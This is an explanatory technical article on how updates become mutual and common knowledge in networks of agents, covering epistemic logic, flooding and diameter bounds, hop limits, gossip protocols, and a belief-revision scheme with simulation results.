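# How an update becomes common knowledge in a network of agents, and when the network's diameter bounds the time

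## What it means for a group to know something

A fact is common knowledge in a group when every member knows it, every member knows that every member knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists study common knowledge because groups often need it before they can act together. It is much harder to achieve than everyone simply knowing the fact. In a network of agents (people, robots or programs) that pass news along links, the group can still be unable to act together on the news after everyone has received it.

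Suppose three robots are carrying a girder towards a bridge that they wrongly believe is sound. An operator sends each robot a separate message saying that the bridge is down, and no robot sees the others' messages. The robots need to stop at the same instant, because if one stops while the others walk on, the girder falls. Every robot now knows that the bridge is down, but robot A can't safely stop, because for all A knows, the others have heard nothing and will keep walking. B and C are in the same position. Telling A that B and C got their messages would not fix this, because A can work out that B still doesn't know whether A has heard and so will keep walking.

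Geurts (2024) gives another pair of cases with the same structure. In the first, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. In the second, she sends one message addressed to both of them. Both men know she is coming in either case, but only the joint message makes it common ground between them.

Without the operator, one robot discovers that the bridge is down and passes the news to the robots it can reach. To work out in which round they can all stop together, we need to define precisely the network, time, and what it means for an agent to know something.

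### The network

A directed network is a set of agents and a set of one-way links between them. A link from A to B lets A send messages to B and makes B an out-neighbour of A. B can send messages back only if there is also a link from B to A. In this example, the robots have four links: A→B, A→C, B→C and C→A.

The distance from one agent to another is the number of links on the shortest path that follows the links in their direction. It can differ in the two directions. Here the distance is 1 from A to B but 2 from B to A, because the shortest path from B to A goes through C. An agent's eccentricity is the largest distance from it to any other agent.

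| From | To A | To B | To C | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | – | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | – | 2 |

The diameter, $D$, is the largest eccentricity in the network (2 for the robots), and the radius is the smallest (1). News from A reaches everybody in one step, while news from B or C takes two. Without the link A→C, the network would be a ring, A→B→C→A. Every agent in the ring has eccentricity 2, so its radius and diameter are the same.

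A network is strongly connected if every agent can reach every other by following links in their direction. The robots' network is strongly connected, but deleting the link C→A would change that, since nothing B or C learned could reach A. The distance from B to A would then be infinite by convention, and so would the diameter. News that started at A would still reach everyone in one step, but strong connection depends on the worst case over all starting agents.

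### Rounds and runs

Time advances in rounds, which the agents count on a shared clock. In each round, every agent may send a message to each of its out-neighbours, and those messages arrive before the round ends. An agent's messages can depend only on information it had when the round began, so news crosses at most one link per round. "Time $m$" is the moment when $m$ rounds have passed.

*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) presents a simple model of knowledge. At each time, every agent has a local state that encodes the information available to it. The environment also has a state, which covers everything relevant that the agents' states leave out. A run is one complete possible history, giving all of these states at times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A system is the set of all runs that could occur, and a point $(r,m)$ is run $r$ at time $m$.

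Two points are indistinguishable to agent $i$, written $(r,m)\sim_i(r',m')$, if $i$ has the same local state at both. With a shared clock, every local state includes the time, so an agent can always tell different times apart. We then only need to consider which *runs* the agent cannot tell apart at the current time.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, discuss several options for how much a local state should contain. If it holds only the agent's current memory, the agent can forget things. If it holds the agent's complete history (what it started with, plus everything it has sent and received), the agent makes the finest distinctions possible. Complete histories are the natural choice for proving that something takes at least a given number of rounds, because if agents cannot perform an action even with complete histories, they cannot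 perform it at all. The robots keep complete histories. A drawback is that an agent then counts as knowing everything that follows from its history, even what it has never worked out, and a real program may work out much less.

The assumptions about the system are built into the set of runs, where they are easy to overlook. If messages can get lost, the set must include runs in which they do, because otherwise no agent can consider a loss possible. Halpern and Moses point out that any fact that holds at every point of the system is automatically common knowledge. So a modeller who draws the same four links in every run has assumed that each robot knows the map, knows that the others know it, and so on indefinitely.

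### From one agent's knowledge to the group's

Agent $i$ knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ holds in every run that $i$ cannot tell from the actual one:

$$(r,m)\models K_i\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad (r',m)\models\varphi \text{ for every run } r' \text{ with } (r',m)\sim_i(r,m).$$

Knowledge in this sense implies truth, because the actual run is always among those that $i$ cannot distinguish from it. An agent can believe something false, but only when the actual run is not among the possibilities it finds plausible. The robots believed that the bridge was sound, but they never knew it, because it wasn't. Sun points out in *R-Mod* that an agent can change a belief by re-ranking which possibilities it finds plausible, but if $\varphi$ is false, no re-ranking will make the agent know $\varphi$.

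(It also helps to pick a $\varphi$ that stays true. An agent that knew at three o'clock that it was three o'clock doesn't know it at four, however good its memory. "The bridge was down at time 0" causes no such trouble.)

For a group of agents, $E\varphi$ means that every agent in it knows $\varphi$. This is mutual knowledge. Applying $E$ repeatedly gives nested knowledge: $E^2\varphi$ means that everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$, and in general $E^{k+1}\varphi = E\,E^k\varphi$. Common knowledge is all of these levels at once:

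$$C\varphi \;=\; E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Each level implies the ones below it. Halpern and Moses note that the levels sometimes coincide. When processors share one memory and base their knowledge on its contents, a fact is common knowledge as soon as any of them knows it. In a network where each agent has its own memory, every level is strictly stronger than the one below it.

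The muddy children puzzle is the standard demonstration that the difference between levels can determine what agents are able to do. In a group of children, $k$ have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead but their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children answer truthfully and simultaneously each time. They all say no the first $k-1$ times, and the muddy children say yes the $k$th time. If $k=2$ and Alice and Bob are the muddy children, Bob's first no tells Alice that he can see mud on somebody. She sees none on anyone except Bob, so she must be muddy herself.

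With two muddy children, Alice and Bob, the father's announcement told everyone something they could already see. Yet without it they would go on saying no forever, because Alice thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she did not know that Bob knew. In general, with $k$ muddy children, $E^{k-1}$ holds before the father speaks but $E^k$ does not, and the muddy children need $E^k$. Halpern and Moses add that it would not have helped at all if he had told each child privately, without the others noticing, which is more or less how the operator told the robots.

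For some tasks, no finite level is enough. The best-known example is the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals who can communicate only through messengers must attack together or not at all.

### Common knowledge as reachability

Halpern and Moses give an equivalent description of common knowledge that avoids having to check an infinite list of conditions one at a time. They treat the points of the system as a graph, in which a line labelled $i$ joins two points whenever agent $i$ cannot tell them apart. By definition, $E\varphi$ holds at a point exactly when $\varphi$ holds at every point one line away. If $E^k\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every point $k$ lines can reach, then $E^{k+1}\varphi$ requires this of every point one line away, so $\varphi$ must hold at every point $k+1$ lines can reach. By induction, $C\varphi$ holds at a point exactly when $\varphi$ holds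 at every point reachable from it through a finite chain of lines.

Most of the difficulty arises because the labels may change along the chain. A run can therefore affect what is common knowledge even if every agent in the group has ruled it out.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives an example with four possible states, α, β, γ and δ. Its probabilities aren't needed here. Agent 1 can tell only whether the state is in {α, β} or in {γ, δ}. Agent 2 can tell only whether the state is δ. The actual state is α, and $\varphi$ is "the state is not δ". Agent 1 considers α and β possible, and agent 2 considers α, β and γ possible. $\varphi$ is true in all of these, so both agents know it. But agent 2 can't rule out γ, and in γ agent 1 couldn't rule out δ. Agent 2 therefore doesn't know that agent 1 knows $\varphi$, so $E^2\varphi$ is false. The chain goes from α to γ through agent 2, then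 from γ to δ through agent 1. Chains link all four states, so only what is true in all four is common knowledge between the agents.

Aumann's definition uses partitions. Each agent's information divides the states into cells, and the agent knows which cell contains the actual state but not which state in that cell is the actual one. The meet of two agents' partitions is the finest partition that is at least as coarse as both. A fact is common knowledge when it is true in every state of the meet's cell that contains the actual state. That cell is the set of reachable states.

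Reachability also explains why common knowledge must arrive for all agents in the same round, even though news reaches different agents in different rounds. Suppose that $\varphi$ is common knowledge at time $m+1$ but was not at time $m$. If some agent's local state were the same at both times, a line would join the two points. The same points would then be reachable from each, so $\varphi$ would already have been common knowledge at time $m$. Every agent's local state must therefore change in that step, and no agent can attain common knowledge before the others.

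If the robots have agreed to stop as soon as it is common knowledge that the bridge is down, they will all stop in the same round, because each knows when that round has come. They also need common knowledge to stop together. Halpern and Moses prove that whenever a correct protocol has the generals attack together, the attack is common knowledge between them. The same argument works for any action that agents must take simultaneously under a fixed deterministic rule.

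When a fact is not common knowledge, it is common knowledge that it is not. Ågotnes (2026) confirms in *Common Belief Revisited* that common belief lacks this property, even among agents whose individual beliefs are consistent and who are never wrong about what they themselves believe. A robot working from beliefs could therefore be wrongly convinced that all three were ready to stop.

### Where the concept comes from

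According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they know what behaviour to expect from one another, and Robert Nozick described common knowledge in his 1963 doctoral dissertation without developing it. The sociologist Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in a 1967 technical report, which appeared in print in 1969. The philosopher David Lewis published the first full philosophical treatment, *Convention*, the same year. Lewis introduced the term "common knowledge", although his analysis concerns reasons to believe. He later called the term "unfortunate" because what a group holds in this way need not be knowledge, or even true.

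Stephen Schiffer, in *Meaning* (1972), independently defined common knowledge using chains of the form "$i$ knows that $j$ knows that … $\varphi$". In 1976, Aumann defined it using partitions to prove that people with the same prior probabilities cannot have common knowledge of differing posteriors.

The term "mutual knowledge" has two meanings in this literature. Schiffer used it for the full, endless hierarchy, which everyone now calls common knowledge. In current usage it means only $E$, the state the robots were in when none of them could stop.

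### Two readings of one claim

*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) studies agents that revise their beliefs only on validated evidence. It gives the worst-case time for every agent to hold all the evidence as exactly the network's diameter, $D$, or infinity if the network is not strongly connected. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) gives the diameter as an upper bound on the time to mutual knowledge.

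Both of these are statements about $E$. But "the diameter bounds the time" could also mean that the update is *common* knowledge by round $D$, which is what someone waiting to stop the robots would want it to mean. The two readings differ even in a very small case. Let A discover at time 0 that the bridge is down and tell B and C in round 1. At time 1 everyone knows. Suppose, however, that B isn't sure which links exist, so the system also includes a run in which the link A→C is missing and the network is the plain ring. B receives the same message from A in both runs, so it cannot tell them apart, and in the ring C has heard nothing by time 1. So B does not know that C knows, and $E^2$ fails, even though every message in the actual run arrived.

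An update becomes mutual knowledge by round $D$ if the network is strongly connected, messages arrive reliably in one round, and agents forward what they hear. Common knowledge by the same round also depends on what the agents can assume about one another and the network, including which links exist and when the update was first sent.

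## How long an update takes to reach every agent

In the robots' network, the number of rounds an update takes to reach every agent equals the eccentricity of the agent where it starts. The same is true of any network with reliable one-round delivery if every agent passes the update on as soon as it can, and no other rule spreads it faster.

### The flooding rule

In flooding, an agent forwards each update to all its out-neighbours in the round after first receiving it. The agents don't need a map of the network. Each keeps one bit per update, `seen`, which starts as false.

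1. At time 0 the source sets `seen` to true, and in round 1 it sends the update to all its out-neighbours.
2. An agent that receives the update in round $r$ while `seen` is false sets it to true, and in round $r+1$ it sends the update to all its out-neighbours.
3. An agent that receives the update while `seen` is true ignores it.

Each agent sends a given update in only one round, so each link carries at most one copy of it.

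In flooding, an agent at distance $k$ from the source first has the update at time $k$. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) proves by induction on the distance that the update arrives *by* time $k$. The source has the update at time 0. Suppose every agent at distance $k$ has it by time $k$, and let $v$ be an agent at distance $k+1$. The agent just before $v$ on a shortest path from the source is at distance $k$, so it has the update by time $k$ and sends it to $v$ in round $k+1$ at the latest.

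To show that $v$ can't know the update sooner, compare the actual run with one in which the update is false, so the source has nothing to discover, but everything else, including any coin flips, is the same. We prove by induction that at time $k$, every agent further than $k$ from the source has the same local state in both runs. This holds at time 0, when only the source's state differs. Suppose it holds at time $k$, and take an agent $v$ further than $k+1$ from the source. Every agent with a link to $v$ is further than $k$ from the source, because otherwise $v$ would be within $k+1$. Those agents therefore behave identically in both runs during round $k+1$, so $v$ still has the same local state in both runs when the round ends. Since the update is false in one of the runs, $v$ does not know it.

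This second half applies to every protocol because it doesn't use the flooding rule. It also covers agents that signal by silence. If all agents normally send "all well" every round and raise an alarm by not sending it, the alarm still crosses only one link per round.

Write $T(s)$ for the time by which every agent has an update that starts at $s$. Then

$$T(s)=\max_v d(s,v)=\text{the eccentricity of } s, \qquad \max_s T(s)=D.$$

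The time an update takes to reach every agent is exactly the eccentricity of its source. If the source is unknown, the diameter is the best guarantee, because an update from at least one source takes that long. The diameter is therefore the exact time for the worst source, as in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, and an upper bound for any other, as in Alshammari and Bennis.

Both results require the network to be strongly connected. If no path leads from $u$ to $v$, then $v$ is further than $k$ from $u$ for every $k$, so by the argument above $v$ never learns what $u$ discovers. A strongly connected network of $n$ agents has diameter at most $n-1$, since a shortest path never visits the same agent twice. Someone who knows only the number of agents can therefore use $n-1$ in place of the diameter.

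### Six agents

Take six agents in a one-way ring, A→B→C→D→E→F→A, and add a shortcut B→E. The distances are as follows.

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D | To E | To F | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 1 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | – | 4 |

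The radius is 3 and the diameter is 5. Flooding from A and from D gives:

| Time | Who has an update from A | Who has an update from D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | D |
| 1 | A, B | D, E |
| 2 | A, B, C, E | D, E, F |
| 3 | all six | D, E, F, A |
| 4 | all six | D, E, F, A, B |
| 5 | all six | all six |

When the update starts at A, B sends it to C and E in the same round, and the two copies cover the rest of the ring in parallel. When it starts at D, it reaches E before B, so the shortcut only sends E an update it already has. Without the shortcut, every agent's eccentricity would be 5. The shortcut lowers it for A, B and F, but the diameter remains 5. Adding a second link, from E back to B, would reduce the diameter to 4.

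An operator who can choose where an update enters the network should therefore choose A or B. Every agent has the update three rounds later, but whether it is common knowledge by then depends on what the agents know about the network.

All six ring links are needed for every agent's updates to reach every other agent. Without F→A, updates from D, E or F can't reach A, B or C. If D→E is missing, D still receives every other agent's updates but can't send its own to anyone.

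### Computing the diameter

Breadth-first search uses a map of the network to find the distances from one agent to the others. It puts the source at level 0, the source's out-neighbours at level 1, those agents' unplaced out-neighbours at level 2, and so on. This simulates flooding, and the number of the last level is the source's eccentricity. One search looks at each of the $m$ links once, so searching from all $n$ agents takes about $n\cdot m$ steps. That is 42 steps for the six agents and ten million for 1,000 agents with ten out-links each, which a modern computer can do quickly.

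For a much larger network, two searches give a range for the diameter. *Revisiting Diameter in Directed Graphs* (Bals, Blikstad and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. The first search starts at any agent $u$ and finds the largest distance from $u$. The second follows the links backwards from $u$ and finds the largest distance *to* $u$. The diameter is at least the larger of these two distances and at most their sum, because any agent can reach any other through $u$. If either search misses an agent, the network is not strongly connected. For A the two distances are 3 and 4, so the diameter is between 4 and 7.

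Faster exact methods matter mostly in theory. In a dense network, repeated matrix multiplication is faster than searching from every agent. For sparse networks, Bals and colleagues study a version of the diameter that ignores unreachable pairs. They prove that even estimating it to better than a factor of 3/2 takes close to $m^2$ steps if the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true. The conjecture is that no algorithm finds two perpendicular vectors among $n$ much faster than by checking every pair. Its main support was a stronger hypothesis that implied it. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, but Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* that the conjecture itself is still open.

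When links have unequal delays, the distance from one agent to another is the smallest total delay, in rounds, along any path between them. Dijkstra's algorithm, which always extends the quickest path found so far, then replaces breadth-first search. If F→A takes four rounds instead of one, the path from E to D takes eight rounds and the diameter rises from 5 to 8, although no path has more links than before. A's eccentricity is still 3, because A doesn't need that link to reach any other agent. B's rises to 6, so A is now the only good place to introduce an update.

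When delays vary, the classical algorithms for finding the distances between all pairs of $n$ agents take about $n^3$ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponent to 2.9995 with an algorithm that the AI model Claude discovered. This is the first improvement to the exponent, but for 1,000 agents it reduces the number of steps by only about a third of one percent, before counting any overhead.

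### Setting a hop limit

Many systems give each message a hop limit, which drops by one at every link. Agents don't forward a message once its limit reaches zero. With equal delays, an update with limit $L$ reaches exactly the agents within distance $L$ of the source. To reach every agent, the limit must be at least the source's eccentricity, or the diameter if any agent might be the source. With a limit of 3, an update from A reaches everyone, but one from D stops at A, so B and C never receive it.

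When delays are unequal, a limit slightly above the minimum can stop an update from reaching every agent. Suppose B→E takes four rounds, every other link takes one, and an update starts at A with a limit of 4. The copy that goes through C and D reaches E first, at time 4, with no hops left. The copy on the slow link arrives at time 5 with two hops left, but E ignores it because it has already seen the update, so F never gets it. A limit of 3 would have worked because the first copy would have stopped at D, and a limit of 5 would also have worked. Setting the limit to $n-1$ works in general, since the quickest path to an agent never has more links than that. Alternatively, agents can forward an update again whenever a copy arrives with more hops left than any earlier one.

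Flooding stops without a hop limit if agents remember what they have seen, but it may need one if they don't. *On The Termination of a Flooding Process (2019)* proves that memoryless flooding stops in fewer than $2n+1$ rounds when links run both ways and no agent sends the message straight back where it came from. This doesn't hold for one-way links. In the six-agent network, an update would circle the ring forever.

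### Common network shapes

How fast the diameter grows with the number of agents depends almost entirely on the shape of the network.

| Network | Diameter, 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Messages per update, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed ring | 9 | 99 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Undirected ring | 5 | 50 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Small-world (undirected ring, one random shortcut each) | at least 2 | at least 6 | at least 9 | 3,000 |
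| Doubling network (two out-links each) | 4 | 7 | 10 | 1,998 |
| Star | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1,998 |
| Complete graph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 999,000 |

The message counts assume plain flooding, with one copy on every link, and count a two-way link as two.

A small-world graph has mostly local links plus some long-range ones, and its diameter depends on where the long-range links land. If every agent has three neighbours, an update can reach at most 3 new agents in the first round, 6 in the second, 12 in the third and so on, for a total of $3\cdot 2^k-2$ after $k$ rounds, counting the source. The update can't reach every agent until this total is at least the number of agents, which sets a minimum number of rounds. When the long-range links are random, the update usually takes only a few rounds more than this minimum.

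A designer can also place the shortcuts deliberately. In the doubling network, agents are numbered from 0 to $n-1$, and agent $i$ has out-links to $2i$ and $2i+1$, modulo $n$. After $k$ rounds the update has reached a block of $2^k$ consecutive numbers, so it has reached everyone once $2^k\ge n$. For a thousand agents this takes 10 rounds, compared with 999 in a directed ring.

The star appears to offer the best combination of speed and message count in the table, with a diameter of 2 and slightly fewer messages than an undirected ring. However, the hub has to send 999 messages in one round, and if it fails, no updates get through.

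### Many updates and narrow links

So far we have assumed that a link can carry any number of updates per round. Suppose instead that each link carries only one, and that D discovers 20 things at once. D has only one out-link, so the last update leaves in round 20 and reaches C at time 24. In general, if $k$ updates start at one agent and queue behind each other, the last one reaches every agent by time $k-1$ plus the source's eccentricity, so when $k$ is large, the time depends mostly on $k$ and very little on the diameter.

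More paths speed up delivery if the sender can split the updates between them. *Broadcast in Almost Mixing Time (2025)* describes a method for sending $k$ updates that covers the network with $S$ spanning trees (sets of links that reach every agent without loops), each of height at most $H$, and sends $k/S$ updates down each tree. This takes on the order of $(H+k/S)\cdot W$ rounds if at most $W$ trees share any link. *Fast Broadcast in Highly Connected Networks (2024)* shows that any protocol needs at least on the order of $k/\lambda$ rounds, where $\lambda$ is the smallest number of links whose removal disconnects the network.

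Combining information from the whole group, for instance to count the agents, can take many more rounds than the diameter when links are one-way. In *The Complexity of Data Aggregation in Directed Networks*, Kuhn and Oshman study strongly connected directed networks in which each agent broadcasts one message of at most $B$ bits per round and does not know who receives it. With two-way links, counting $n$ agents takes on the order of $D$ rounds, where $D$ is the diameter. With one-way links, it can take on the order of $n/B$ rounds, even if the diameter is 2 and every agent knows this.

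The proof uses two base stations that every agent can hear. Some agents can transmit to the first station, some to the second and some to both. Each station can count the agents it hears, but adding the two numbers counts the overlap twice. To correct for this, the stations have to compare their lists, and they can exchange only about $2B$ bits per round. This comparison is known to take on the order of $n$ bits of two-party communication, even if the stations use randomness and accept a constant chance of error. With a million agents and 20-bit messages, $n/B$ is 50,000, although a single short update would still reach everyone in two rounds.

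Agents can finish much sooner if they only need an estimate of the network's size. *Distributed Computation in Wireless and Dynamic Networks* (Oshman, 2012) reports that agents can estimate the size of a fixed network to within a constant factor in $O(D)$ rounds, with high probability.

Agents that know $D$ can find the smallest value any of them holds in $D$ rounds if each one keeps forwarding the smallest value it has heard so far. Agents that don't know $D$ also have the right answer by then, but they may not be able to tell that it's final, because an agent they haven't heard from might hold a smaller value. Kuhn and Oshman prove that ruling this out can take on the order of $\sqrt{n/B}$ rounds in a network of diameter 2, or about 220 rounds for the million agents above.

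In that proof, the agents form a ring made up of segments, and most members of a segment may be out of range of both stations, so their news has to travel along the ring. To stop after $t$ rounds, the stations must rule out any hidden segment longer than about $t$. Checking the roughly $n/t$ segments takes on the order of $n/t$ bits, and $t$ rounds carry only about $tB$ bits. So $tB$ must be at least on the order of $n/t$, which means $t$ must be at least on the order of $\sqrt{n/B}$.

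### Random gossip

Flooding also assumes that an agent can contact all its out-neighbours in the same round. In gossip protocols, each agent contacts only one per round. This saves a lot of messages in dense networks, but the diameter is then only a lower limit on the time, and the actual time is often much longer.

If agents can only send the update, each to one other agent per round, the number that have it can at most double each round. *Forwarding Without Repeating* (Gripon, Skachek and Rabbat, 2012) therefore gives $\log_2 n$ rounds as a second lower limit for $n$ agents. A complete graph of 1,000 agents has diameter 1 but needs at least 10 rounds. A star of the same size needs 999, because the hub has to send to the others one at a time. If agents can also ask for the update, and the hub can answer them all at once, everyone in the star has it within two rounds, because each outer agent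 can call only the hub.

Bottlenecks cause longer delays. *Fast Gossip-Based Rumor Spreading Using Small Messages* (Dufoulon, Moses and Pandurangan, 2026) uses the example of two complete graphs of equal size joined by a single link. The diameter is 3, so flooding would take at most three rounds. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 agents in total, and each calls one random neighbour every round to exchange news. The agent at either end of the link has 500 neighbours, so it calls across with probability 1/500 each round. A call from either end can carry the update across, so the expected wait is about 250 rounds.

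The general bound for this kind of gossip is on the order of $(\log n)/\Phi$ rounds, where $\Phi$ is the network's conductance, a measure between 0 and 1 that is small when there is a bottleneck. Agents that choose whom to call more cleverly can finish in close to $D$ rounds, where $D$ is the diameter, but earlier methods for doing this needed messages whose length grew in proportion to $n$. Dufoulon and colleagues keep messages short and finish in about $D+\sqrt n$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, where the previous best was $\sqrt{nD}$. With 10,000 agents and a diameter of 100, this reduces the time from 1,000 rounds to 200, ignoring logarithmic factors. They conjecture that this is the best possible bound with short messages.

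Gossip can spread many updates at once if the agents combine them. *Order Optimal Information Spreading Using Algebraic Gossip* (Avin, Borokhovich and colleagues, 2011) analyses a protocol in which each message is a random linear combination of everything the sender holds. An agent that has collected $k$ independent combinations can solve for all $k$ updates. If no agent has more than a fixed number of neighbours, this takes on the order of $k+D$ rounds, where $D$ is the network's diameter, which is similar to the time flooding takes to send a queue of $k$ updates. For $n$ agents, the time is on the order of $k+n$ rounds in a line and $k+\sqrt n$ in a square grid.

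These gossip times hold in expectation or with high probability, which can be a serious weakness for a group that has to act in one particular round. In the six-agent network, B might by chance pick E every time, so there is no round by which C is certain to have the update. Gripon and colleagues remove the uncertainty by having each agent remember whom it has already told and never send the same update to the same out-neighbour twice. A single update then reaches everyone within $D$ times the largest number of out-links that any agent has, which is 10 rounds for the six agents. The actual worst case is 6 rounds, one more than flooding, because only B has a choice to make.

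## From a detected contradiction to a revised belief

Flooding starts once one agent has the update. Before that, some agent must notice that an old belief no longer fits the facts and work out what to believe instead. This can take much longer than passing on the result. Alshammari and Bennis propose a scheme that covers the whole process, and in their simulations the network's diameter accounts for only a small part of the delay.

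### Noticing that something is wrong

Each agent keeps a set of possible worlds and uses it to predict its next observation. Observations are noisy, so a single bad prediction proves little. The agent counts how many of its last $L$ predictions missed by more than a set threshold, and declares a contradiction when the count is high enough. In one simulation, an agent needs 12 misses larger than 1.4 within 30 steps to declare a contradiction.

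Until it detects a contradiction, an agent only crosses off worlds that new information rules out. This stops working when the agent's belief is false. Sink (2026), in *Simplicial Semantics for Belief Revision*, points out that if an agent believes $\varphi$ and then hears an announcement that $\varphi$ is false, crossing off worlds leaves it with none, so it has to bring back worlds it had ruled out. Alshammari and Bennis call crossing off worlds "refining" and bringing them back "revising", and most of their scheme concerns when to revise and what to revise to.

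### From evidence to a report

After declaring a contradiction, the agent gathers evidence about a fixed list of rival hypotheses. Suppose a robot's scans no longer match an intact bridge. The bridge may be down, the river may have flooded it, or the scanner may be faulty. For each pair of hypotheses, the robot keeps a running score of how much better one explains the scans than the other. A hypothesis's lead is its smallest margin over any rival. If "down" is 15 ahead of "flooded" but only 9 ahead of "faulty scanner", its lead is 9. If the robot needs a lead of 13 to accept a hypothesis, it keeps gathering evidence.

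In the simulations these scores are log-likelihood ratios. If two hypotheses predict average rewards that differ by $\Delta$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, each observation increases the true hypothesis's lead by $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ on average. An observation for which both predict the same average reward adds nothing. For $\Delta=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the lead grows by an average of 0.5 per observation, so a margin of 13 takes about 26 observations. Doubling $\sigma$ quadruples that number.

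The chance that a wrong hypothesis ever gets 13 points ahead of the true one is at most $e^{-13}$, about 1 in 440,000. This holds only if the true hypothesis is on the list and the agent models the noise correctly.

Once a hypothesis reaches the margin, the agent broadcasts a signed message containing the hypothesis, its lead and the time. The message's hop limit equals the network's diameter, so it reaches every agent. If reports conflict, every agent adopts the hypothesis with the largest reported lead.

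This last rule does not take into account how many agents agree. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and one agent reports the wrong one with a lead of 14 while three others report the right one with leads of 13.5 each. The group adopts the wrong one. If the four agents' observations are independent, adding up their scores would put the right one 26.5 points ahead.

### The time budget

The scheme relies on three assumptions. Assumption 1 is that the network is strongly connected and that messages cross each link reliably within one time step, as in flooding. Assumption 2 is that at least one agent detects the change within a fixed number of steps. Assumption 3 sets a minimum time $\delta$ between changes.

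Let $t_v$ be the time of the change, $t_{\text{det}}$ the time at which the first agent declares a contradiction, and $\tau_{\max}$ the time at which the last of the detecting agents sends its report. If $t_{\text{rec}}$ is the time by which every agent has adopted the winning hypothesis, then

$$t_{\text{rec}}-t_v \;\le\; \underbrace{(t_{\text{det}}-t_v)}_{\text{detection}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\tau_{\max}-t_{\text{det}})}_{\text{evidence gathering}} \;+\; \underbrace{D}_{\text{propagation}}.$$

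For example, 12 agents on a two-way ring form a network of diameter 6. Suppose a change happens at step 1,400. Detection takes 30 steps, so the first agent declares a contradiction at step 1,430. Gathering evidence takes another 120 steps, and the last report goes out at step 1,550. Propagation takes 6 more, so every agent has revised its belief by step 1,556. Propagation accounts for about 4% of the total delay.

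The budget also shows whether a deadline is feasible. Alshammari and Bennis require agents to recover within 550 steps. If detection takes at most 30 steps, the 12 agents have 514 steps left for gathering evidence. A ring of 300 agents, which has diameter 150, would have 370 steps left.

Detecting a change within 30 steps is difficult. In the simulation with the 1.4 threshold, average rewards lie between 0.1 and 1.2, so they can drop by at most 1.1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. If the prediction error is the difference between the expected and the actual reward, even the largest possible drop causes a miss only 27% of the time. That is about 8 misses in 30 steps, but the agent needs 12. Some agents will therefore detect the change much later than others by chance.

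### What the simulations found

In the main simulation, 12 agents on a two-way ring repeatedly choose among 16 actions for 2,500 steps. Each action pays a noisy reward around a fixed average, which is the same for every agent. At step 1,400 the averages change and a different action becomes the best. Alshammari and Bennis ran 10 trials at each of two noise levels and compared four methods:

- **Alone:** agents don't communicate, and they adapt by gradually discounting old rewards.
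- **Averaging:** agents also discount old rewards, but average their statistics with their neighbours' at every step.
- **Reports:** agents learn alone and use the new scheme to report changes. Alshammari and Bennis call this LightCoop-Kripke.
- **Reports and averaging:** agents do both.

The two methods that used reports recovered faster than the two that didn't. Averaging without reports caused a larger drop in reward than working alone, because the agents' shared estimates were out of date. But once a few agents had found the new best action, averaging quickly spread that information to the others.

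Combining reports with averaging gave the fastest recovery, but at the lower noise level it also produced false alarms before the change. Each false alarm reduced the group's reward by 10–25% for 40–50 steps, because shared statistics led many agents to start gathering evidence at the same time. With reports alone, false alarms did not coincide, so they caused no visible drop.

Alshammari and Bennis then repeated the noisier simulation with 10, 150 and 300 agents, on rings and on small-world networks. They also tested a "fast" version of the reports method, in which an agent adopts a hypothesis as soon as its own evidence reaches the margin and switches later if a stronger report arrives. The next table gives the number of steps until the average reward returned to a steady level.

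| Method | Ring, 10 agents | Ring, 150 | Ring, 300 | Small-world, 10 | Small-world, 150 | Small-world, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Averaging | 600 | 650 | 650 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Reports | 400 | 750 | 950 | 360 | 600 | 800 |
| Reports, fast | 350 | 400 | 410 | 350 | 400 | 400 |
| Reports and averaging | 160 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 120 | 130 |

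The simulation ends 1,100 steps after the change, so the agents working alone may never have fully recovered. Total messages over the whole simulation were as follows.

| Method | Ring, 10 agents | Ring, 150 | Ring, 300 | Small-world, 10 | Small-world, 150 | Small-world, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 50,000 | 750,000 | 1,500,000 | 100,000 | 1,500,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Reports (either version) | 20 | 15,750 | 54,000 | 24 | 4,860 | 13,086 |
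| Reports and averaging | 50,010 | 765,750 | 1,581,000 | 100,020 | 1,505,100 | 3,017,280 |

On a ring of 300 agents, the reports method sends less than 4% as many messages as averaging. Alshammari and Bennis's figures for messages per agent per step are too high for the larger groups, apparently because they divided by 10 agents throughout. Averaging on the ring sends 2 messages per agent per step at every size, not the 30 or 60 they report.

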